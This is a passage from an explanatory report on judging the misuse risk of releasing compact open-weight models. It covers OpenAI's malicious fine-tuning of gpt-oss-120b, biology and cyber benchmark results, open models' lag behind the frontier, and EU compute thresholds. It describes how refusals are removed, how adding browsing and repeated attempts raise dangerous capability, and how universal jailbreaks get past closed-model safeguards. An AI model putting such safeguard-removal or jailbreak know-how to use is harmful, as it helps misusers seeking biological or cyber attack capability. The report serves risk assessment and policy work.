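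OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so if the altered gpt-oss-120b did worse than o3, the researchers could infer that it was below High too. This inference depends on o3's rating being correct, and there was little room for error in biology. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology.

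### What the biology tests found

OpenAI used four internal biology tests. The expert figures in the table come from people with relevant doctorates, except the first, which is OpenAI's approximation.

| Test | Altered model compared with o3 | Altered model compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on creating a biological threat | Lower | Above the approximate expert score of 20% |
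| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which people seldom write down | One point higher | Above a strong expert (63%), below the experts' most common answers (80%) |
| ProtocolQA, in a version without answer options | Lower | Below the median expert (42%) |
| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished procedures | Lower | Below a strong expert (36.4%) |

A "strong expert" here is one at the 80th percentile, who did better than about four-fifths of the experts. The one-point lead over o3 means very little. The study used a nearly final version of the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which gives results for the final version, puts o3 first on that test as well.

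Outside tests by SecureBio put the altered model closer to o3. On average, it did about as well as o3 on four sets of written questions. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also gave it longer design tasks and had people probe it by hand. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio judged overall that the model was still less reliable than o3 and gave answers with less depth.

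Most of the improvement over the released model came from removing refusals and from web browsing. The modified model was still weakest at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it on procedures with mistakes inserted by o3. A model that fails after such training is more likely to lack the skill than one that fails without it. The result is imprecise, however, because TroubleshootingBench compares models with experts on only 52 questions. A score near the experts' 36.4% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

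OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that the altered model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The biology conclusion seems to depend heavily on ProtocolQA, the error-finding test. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. One outside reviewer advised OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap.

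METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for rating a model High, including which expert scores it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them, so outsiders can't check exactly where the threshold for High was. We can be fairly confident about how the altered model compared with o3 on these tests, but less confident about how far it was from High.

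Reviews by METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang improved the study. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. One recommendation led OpenAI to repeat ProtocolQA because an earlier version had overestimated the models' performance. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its review. It says this didn't change its conclusions, but that it removed a reference to differences between a draft and the published paper.

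### What the cybersecurity tests found

Some of the cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model had to break into a program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The others used a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which the model had to carry out a long attack by itself.

OpenAI trained its altered cyber model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept a harder, professional set for the final test. Training raised the score on the professional set slightly, by less than the margin of error. The altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3. OpenAI also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than 4 points.

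The researchers give three reasons why training helped so much less than in biology. First, the released model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Second, browsing hardly mattered, because the altered model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Third, most of its failures weren't specific to security. It wasted time on slow commands, gave up on promising approaches and had trouble using its tools. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b extensively to work through long tasks, and more practice on hacking challenges did little to correct these problems.

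No model, including o3, completed any of the five cyber ranges without help. The study implies that some models succeeded with hints, but according to the model card, none did even then. Either way, the unaided result was good evidence that these models couldn't yet carry out a long attack alone. It doesn't rule out occasional success, because OpenAI ran only 30 trials. A model with a 9.5% chance of completing a range on each try would fail all 30 about one time in twenty.

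### What repeated attempts add

A misuser doesn't need a model to be reliable if failure costs little. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in 20 tries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

A model with a 5% chance of solving each challenge on every try would pass about 75% of them after 28 tries. Real scores rise more slowly because challenges differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 50% chance at ten of a test's 100 challenges and no chance at the other 90. It also averages 5% per try. After 20 tries, it will almost certainly have solved all ten, and its score will stay at 10% however many more tries it gets.

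Wallace and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated how many tries their model would need on the professional challenges. They fitted a curve of this form to its results:

share solved within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where m = kᵅ

Here p is the chance of success on one try, and α measures how much each further try adds. If α is 1, the tries are independent and the formula is the same as the one above. If α is smaller, later tries repeat the failures of earlier ones. With an invented α of 0.5, 20 tries would count as only √20 ≈ 4.5 independent ones, and a 5% chance per try would give about a 20% chance of at least one success, instead of 64%.

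The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They call the estimate naive, and it is probably a long extrapolation, because OpenAI normally runs each challenge 16 times. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If it can't solve some of them, its solve rate could level off below 75%, however many tries it gets.

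Whether 367 tries are an obstacle depends on the crime. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program can run that many tries unnoticed, while hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably alert its owner. An attacker who doesn't care which target they hit needs only one success, so the share of challenges solved may understate the danger.

In biology, the misuser also has to know which try succeeded. A program can check immediately whether a hacking attempt worked, but a novice may need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether a protocol works. The misuser could instead ask the model many times and take its most common answer. OpenAI tried this on the tacit-knowledge questions and found no improvement. Voting helps only when the model already gives the right answer more often than any other; otherwise it makes a wrong answer look more certain.

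Repeated attempts are more useful when someone can pick out the best result, as with Beam's DNA fragments. Reflection AI also gave Beam ten tasks that test whether a model could get a DNA order past a supplier's safety screening. Beam averaged 27.9%, but 51.6% when only the best of three attempts at each task counted. An assessor should report both figures and say who or what would have to identify the best attempt.

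### Less biology in training, and a browser to make up for it

To make gpt-oss-120b harder to misuse, OpenAI filtered hazardous material from its training text and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To test whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. They trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests. If the halving had worked, o4-mini should have done better in biology, but the two performed about equally.

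The comparison is suggestive, but the two models may have differed in other ways that hid an effect. Halving a dataset is also a mild measure, because if 100 documents mention a fact and the developer removes 50, the model can still learn it from the rest. The finding therefore doesn't show that removing a subject entirely from the data would fail. Tse and colleagues cite several studies in which models that had never seen hazardous text resisted malicious fine-tuning much better than models whose developers had tried to correct them afterwards.

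Wallace and colleagues suggest that a misuser might gain little by training gpt-oss-120b on more biology text. This may be true of ordinary biology text, but they acknowledge that training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out could add more capability than their own method did.

Tse and colleagues also warn that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a search tool provides. Without a browser, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, while gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% correctly and 91.4% incorrectly. A browser could correct many of these errors, so testing a small model without one may make it look much weaker than it would be in use.

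Evaluators have to restrict the browser to stop models from looking up the answers. OpenAI blocked sites such as protocols.io, where scientists publish laboratory procedures. The block made the test fairer, but a real misuser could consult that site and compare a faulty procedure with the published one.

### Where the study may have missed something

The researchers acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's limit. Their training data was small and had gaps. For instance, it included many cryptography challenges but no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were also basic. Other researchers have had better results by splitting a long attack between several copies of a model and tracking the attack's progress. Reflection AI similarly thinks that better software could considerably raise Beam's hacking scores, which it measured with general-purpose software.

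OpenAI also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools. The study therefore underestimates what a misuser could get from those models, which matters for judging how much gpt-oss-120b added to the risk. It also didn't cover actors with more resources than it assumed, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights.

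Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) later extended the approach to models trained on genetic sequences, using malicious fine-tuning to test the models' safeguards in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the open-weight developer Z.AI, now consider such tests necessary before an open-weight release.

### What carries over to a compact model

Wallace and colleagues concentrated on gpt-oss-120b because it was the more capable of the two gpt-oss models, so their study provides little direct evidence about small models. gpt-oss-20b would probably have done worse after the same training, but they didn't measure it. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous ability to large models than to small ones, which also suggests that small models have fewer dangerous abilities hidden by their safeguards.

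However, small models have improved a lot since. Gemma 4 31B roughly matched o3 on the VCT without malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach High.

Further training might also help a small model more than it helped gpt-oss-120b, which had already undergone a lot of reinforcement learning. Phi-4 gained over 11 points on GPQA Diamond when Microsoft trained it further. An assessor should ask how much such training a model has had, because one with little may have more room to improve.

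The same budget also covers a larger share of a small model's original training. If a processor costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second (both figures are invented but realistic), a million dollars would buy 500,000 hours, or about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 11% of the example model's original training compute, and enough to train it on another 4 trillion tokens. Repeating all of its training would cost about $9 million, which is still a seven-figure sum. OpenAI's assumption that a misuser could afford only to add to a model's training, not repeat it, therefore barely holds for a model of this size.

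Few developers have OpenAI's training software, specialised data or staff. Many misusers lack them too, so the study may have overstated what most of them could have done in 2025. But a small developer that fine-tunes its model badly and sees no improvement has learned very little, because a more skilled misuser might succeed. The developer can ask specialists to do the work, as OpenAI did for some of its tests. It can also start by removing refusals and adding a browser, which accounted for most of the gain in biology and cost far less than a full training run.

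Here are some invented results for the example model on the same 100 pathogen questions:

| Version tested | Score |
|---|---|
| As released | 30% |
| Without refusals | 50% |
| Without refusals, with a browser | 58% |
| The same, after further training in biology | 61% |

The assessor should use 61% as the estimate of what a determined misuser could get, and report how much the training cost and whether the score was still rising when training stopped. With 100 questions, the 31-point rise from the released version is too large to be chance, although the last 3-point gain could easily be.

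## Comparing the model with those already available

After further training, the example model answers 61% of the pathogen questions correctly. To judge how much danger its release would add, an assessor has to compare the model with whatever else a misuser could use, because that person may already have something just as good.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Absolute risk is the total risk from a model's abilities, whatever else is available. Suppose the example model would create a 1.5% chance of a serious attack each year if it were the only tool available, but other tools already create a 2% chance and releasing the model would raise that to 2.1%. With these invented figures, the absolute risk is 1.5%, but the marginal risk is only 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such chances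 directly, so assessors compare test scores instead.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models, for example from search engines and closed models.
3. Find out how well existing defences deal with that risk.
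4. Look for evidence that open models add to it.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found too little evidence to say how much open models added to the risk. The answer to the question about defence depends on the field. A software company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, while developing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer.

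### Choosing the baseline

The baseline should include the best open-weight models, the best closed ones, and tools that don't involve AI, such as textbooks, search engines and ready-made hacking software. Here are some invented results on the same 100 pathogen questions:

| What the misuser could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Example model, after further training | 61% |
| Best other compact open-weight model, after the same training | 55% |
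| Best large open-weight model, after the same training | 68% |
| Leading closed model, safeguards switched off | 80% |
| Leading closed model, as the public gets it | 15% |
| A biologist with a search engine | 30% |

The example model leads its compact rival by 6 points, well within the margin of error of about 14 points. If the assessor had tested the rival only as released, and it had refused half the questions, the lead might have looked like 30 points, mostly because the assessor had put less effort into the rival. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b had this weakness because the company didn't fine-tune the rival open models.

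CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of a careful set-up. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out faults. For the mathematics tests it used Z.ai's own prompt, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. It also had access to versions of the closed models without their outer safeguards. But CAISI did not remove the refusals that each model had learned in training, so even this comparison doesn't show the most that someone misusing GLM-5.2 could get from it.

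The closed model's 80% figure shows how far the example model is behind the frontier in ability. The 15% figure usually matters more for marginal risk, because it is closer to what a misuser could get from the closed model today.

Closed and open models can differ widely in what they agree to do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests in which the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

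CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack on a known flaw without stating a malicious purpose. The wording of the requests may explain the difference from SaferAI's result. The difference matters little for the worst case, since anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals.

A closed model that refuses harmful requests still counts towards the baseline, because users can sometimes get past its refusals. The Next Web also reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get past safeguards on many kinds of request, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An assessor should therefore test the public version of a closed model with the jailbreaks that the assumed misuser could find, and report which ones worked.

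### What a small model adds when a larger one is stronger

In the invented table, a large open-weight model beats the example model by 7 points. Releasing the example model might still add risk, because some people could use the small model but not the large one.

Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack. Ten of them can run the large model without anyone noticing, and it gives each a 4% chance of success, so we expect 0.4 successes. The small model gives only a 2% chance, but 50 more people can run it unnoticed. If they all use it, they add 50 × 0.02 = 1 expected success, which is more than the large model contributed. These numbers are invented, and the extra users add nothing if the small model can't give real help with the hardest step of the attack.

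A small model's lower price probably matters less than it seems, because at least one large open-weight model is already cheap to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of one long simulated attack at the developers' advertised prices. An attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being large open-weight models. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Switching from DeepSeek to a small model could save little more than a dollar per attempt.

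Privacy is a more important advantage of a compact model than price. DeepSeek's low price is for a model that runs on somebody else's servers, while users can run a compact model on their own hardware.

Small models can also have freer licences than large ones. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the permissive Apache licence but restricts commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Criminals can ignore the restriction, but legitimate companies generally have to follow it, so they are likely to build more tools around the small model. Anyone misusing that model can then use those tools too.

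### How far open models trail on general benchmarks

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the frontier between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

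Epoch's estimate of how far open models lag depends heavily on what counts as "not significantly better." Epoch redrew its benchmark results at random many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

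Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the difference. Its index score was 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 in November 2025, so K2.6 had not caught up with a model five months older. But Epoch's uncertainty interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the two models may well count as level under the looser rule.

The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. This is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Describing the gap as "four months" may therefore make the difference in ability seem smaller than describing it as "8 points". Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories sometimes don't release their best models.

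A lag also depends on the date of the comparison. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. An assessor who quotes a lag should give the model and the date.

Other estimates are longer. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives CAISI's overall estimate of that model's lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that restrictions on chips and distillation could widen the lag of Chinese models to nine months. This is a forecast, but it gives assessors a reason not to assume that the lag will stay the same.

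### How far they trail in cybersecurity

General scores can hide a large gap in a dangerous skill. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three closed models include one test of each kind, along with a private programming test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
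| ExploitBench (building attacks on known flaws) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.8 and within two points of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, it scored well under half as much as Mythos Preview. The gap is smaller on GPQA Diamond partly because these models all score near the top of its scale, which leaves little room for differences.

AISI's July 2026 study used both short tasks and a long attack. The 70 short tasks cover skills such as finding flaws and reverse-engineering programs. A technically minded non-specialist could do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

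The long attack takes place on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not the best at cybersecurity when it came out.

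AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It treats the cyber range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few ranges. A model that stops at one step may lack the hacking skill for it, or may have lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

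AISI had promised to test Kimi K3 as well, and it and CAISI published the results on 23 July, a few days before the planned release of the weights, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the same range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The other nine must have averaged about 15 steps, so the overall average alone would not show that the model could sometimes finish.

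The range is easier to attack than a well-defended network because nobody is watching for the attack and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

Kimi K3 did worse at building attacks. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The most serious result is making that software run any code the attacker chooses. The leading models managed this for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. With 41 tasks, a model with a true success rate of up to about 7% could still score zero. UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary, and they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model.

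Later evidence doesn't show a steady trend. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 could solve some tasks in a suite of long attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that suite at the end of 2025, and closed models had begun to solve its tasks in early 2026. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with keeping a long operation on course. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at the level the closed frontier had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

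GLM-5.3 also shows why a model's lag should not be treated as fixed. SemiAnalysis reports that it has exactly the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the improvement came from further training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed the release of the weights by two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anyone with enough skill and money could have tried similar training on the published weights of GLM-5.2.

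### Why these results don't transfer to compact models

The open models in these cyber comparisons are all large. SemiAnalysis counts about 753 billion parameters in GLM-5.2, 25 times as many as in the example model, and Kimi K3 is almost four times the size of GLM-5.2. Even if GLM-5.2 is four months behind on short cyber tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model could be much further behind.

In February 2026, Alibaba began offering Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. It scored 144.9 on Epoch's index of general ability, about 12 points behind the best closed model of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6). The best open-weight model of any size, Kimi K2.5 (148.2), was about 8 points behind Gemini. Qwen 3.5 Flash also scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 (147.3), which had come out ten months earlier, although the uncertainty intervals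 overlap widely.

Twelve points is not a huge gap, but we can't work out from it how much the models differ in dangerous skills. On SecureBio's biology tests, Gemma 4 31B came within 4.5 to 8.3 points of Kimi K3. The same two models might be much further apart in a long cyberattack, where small differences at each step compound.

An assessor also shouldn't take the points a large model gains when its safeguards are removed and add them to a small model's score, because the gain tends to grow with model size. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, found this pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters, though these models are old. The only reliable way to compare the example model with those already available is to give them all the same tests.

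### Why a lag is not safety

Even a model well behind the frontier may have reached a threshold that the leading models passed long ago. For example, OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent. If models that run on consumer hardware trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, as Epoch estimated, they would have reached ChatGPT Agent's general level of capability between January and July 2026.

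This is not evidence that any compact model is High. OpenAI applied the label to ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without definite proof that it could help a novice enough to meet the definition. ChatGPT Agent could also browse the web and use other software, so a compact model without such tools would not match it even with the same benchmark scores. Epoch estimated the lag from general benchmarks, not from tests of dangerous skills.

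SecureBio's tests allow a more direct check. Gemma 4 31B roughly matched o3 on virology troubleshooting a year after o3 came out, and ChatGPT Agent came out three months after o3. If small models stayed a year behind on this skill, they would have reached ChatGPT Agent's level around July 2026, at the late end of the projected range. This estimate depends on a single written test.

If compact models are 17 months or less behind the frontier, they will have reached ChatGPT Agent's level by December 2026. They may be further behind than that in some of the skills that matter, but a developer who releases a compact model now can't assume so, and should test the model with a browser and other tools before ruling out High.

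A lag behind the frontier gives people time to prepare. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. He also argues that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest. An open model that is six months behind but does whatever the user asks may be more useful to a criminal than a better closed model that refuses.

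### Danger that builds up in small steps

If every developer compares its model only with the latest one available, the total danger can grow a lot without any single release seeming to add much. Suppose the best available open model scores 40% on a test of 100 questions, and five developers then release models that score 43%, 46%, 49%, 52% and 55%. Each 3-point gain is within the margin of error of about 14 points, so all five developers can truthfully report no significant increase. Yet the last model scores 15 points above the original model, and if the threshold for High were 50%, the fourth release would have crossed it.

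Larger tests would help, but a developer would need more than 2,000 questions to distinguish 43% from 40% with this method, and few dangerous-capability tests have more than a few hundred. Incentives are also part of the problem. A single careless release of a model with weak safeguards raises the baseline for everyone, because every later developer can point to that model and say that their own adds no risk.

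The usual reply is that refusing a release prevents little harm if others have already released an equally capable model. People intent on misuse will download the other model, while hospitals and researchers lose a useful one. This is a good argument when the existing model has equally dangerous skills and is as easy to run in private. It would give some support to releasing the example model if further testing confirmed that its compact rival is about as good. It would give much less support if the only match were a model with trillions of parameters.

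The reply also can't justify releasing the first model to cross a threshold, because no other model has matched it yet. When models differ by as little as 3 points, developers may not notice which release crossed the threshold. They can reduce this problem by comparing each new model with a fixed reference as well as with the latest rival. Suppose the best compact model of two years ago, tested in the same way, scored 35% on the pathogen questions. The example model's 61% is 26 points higher, far too large a gap to be chance, even though its lead over the current rival is not significant.

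The assessor should report both differences and the absolute result. If a result of 61% meant that the example model could help a novice make a known biological agent, the model would be rated High even if ten others could do the same. Those other models would affect how much harm the developer could prevent by withholding this one, but they would not make it less dangerous.

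## Size and training compute as legal triggers

An assessor who knows what the example model can do still has to find out which laws apply to its release. Most laws that single out powerful models identify them by the amount of computation used in training, not by test results, and one older rule also used the number of parameters. A small model can therefore have dangerous abilities without being covered by any of these laws.

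### What a trigger is for

A legal trigger picks out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators want to choose them early, often before training has finished, when there is no model to test. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold:

- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute. It is easy to measure and forecast but only loosely related to risk, so it suits a first filter.
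- A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's High, can decide whether a model needs more safeguards.
- A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. In US aviation, for example, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

Nobody can yet estimate AI's risks well enough to apply a risk threshold directly. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

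A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold has to answer questions about it, but being above or below the threshold doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous.

### The 2023 US order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which led to NTIA's report on open models, used both size and compute. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model that has "at least tens of billions of parameters" and is very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to be (Federal Register, 2023). One such task is helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model that met the definition was still covered if it had safeguards.

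The definition required both a minimum number of parameters and dangerous ability, so it excluded large harmless models but also small dangerous ones. The example model has enough parameters to meet the size condition, but an 8-billion-parameter model with identical skills would not.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order's reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, which makes sense if a specialised model can become dangerous after much less training. Companies with models above the relevant threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests.

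President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (Mondaq, 2026), so the definition and the reporting rule no longer have any force.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act does apply, and it has two compute thresholds. The lower one identifies general-purpose models, which the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes as models that can generate language, or images or video from text, and were trained with more than 10²³ operations. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* traces this approach to the Act's preamble, which treats a billion parameters as a sign that a model is general.

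The higher line is 10²⁵ training operations. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, presumes that a model above this line has "high impact capabilities", which means it poses systemic risk. The developer can contest the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the line, or of expecting it to. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents.

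The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, either on the basis of tests or by its own decision, sometimes after a warning from its scientific panel. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists the number of parameters among the criteria for designation. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A small model that works well as an agent could therefore still be classified as a systemic risk.

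The legal standard is relative. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and any model the Commission designates must have equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Suppose a compact model could coach a novice through making a known pathogen but was a year behind the leading models. Read literally, the law might not cover it on capabilities alone. The Commission would have to argue that the model's impact was equivalent, perhaps because so many people could run it.

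The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-weight developers from two documentation duties, one towards regulators and one towards companies that build on the model. To qualify, developers must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. A licence that restricts commercial use, like the one on the largest Qwen 3.8-Max, may not qualify. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, and they lose the exemption if their model poses systemic risk.

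The Commission's full enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

### Where the example model falls

The example model took about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If it were a mixture-of-experts model with only 3 billion active parameters, the total would be a tenth of that.

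| Line | Operations | Example model | With 3 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 65 times the line | 6.5 times the line |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 65% of the line | 6.5% of the line |
| 2023 US order (revoked) | 10²⁶ | 6.5% of the line | 0.65% of the line |

Both versions are general-purpose models in EU law, and neither is presumed to pose systemic risk. The dense version would cross the systemic-risk threshold if its developer trained it on 56 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. The other version would need 556 trillion. The law would treat the two differently because of how much arithmetic they do per token, even if they stored about as many facts and were equally useful to someone who wanted to misuse them.

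### Distilled and fine-tuned models

These totals cover only the example model's own training. Suppose the developer had distilled it from a larger "teacher" model with a hypothetical 100 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. Training the teacher would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the example model's legal status could depend on whether those operations count toward its total.

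Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's reading of the guidelines, says that the total compute for a distilled or compressed model includes the compute used for the original model as well as the compute used to make the new version. The firm draws this conclusion about the lower threshold. If the same method applies to the higher one, the example model's total would be about 3 × 10²⁵, three times the limit.

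A narrower count gives the opposite result. PPC Land lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the things developers must count. Generating text takes only about two operations per active parameter for each token, because the teacher isn't being trained. If the teacher generated a trillion tokens for the example model, this would add 2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 2 × 10²³ operations. The total would rise by 3%, to 6.7 × 10²⁴, and stay below the threshold.

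The wide count, which includes the teacher's training compute, can catch a distilled model that inherits a dangerous skill without repeating the computation that produced it. But it would also cover tiny distilled models that can do very little, and a developer that distilled its model from a competitor's closed one may not know the teacher's training compute. A developer whose model has a large teacher should therefore ask the Commission which count applies before publishing the weights.

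Fine-tuning by someone other than the original developer seldom creates new legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, they only have to document the changes and the new training data. For the example model, a third is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost $3 million at the invented prices used earlier for a misuser's training budget. A biology start-up could spend $2 million on retraining the model, publish a much more dangerous version, and remain below the limit. Removing the model's refusals would cost far less, so it would also fall below the limit.

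### State laws in the US

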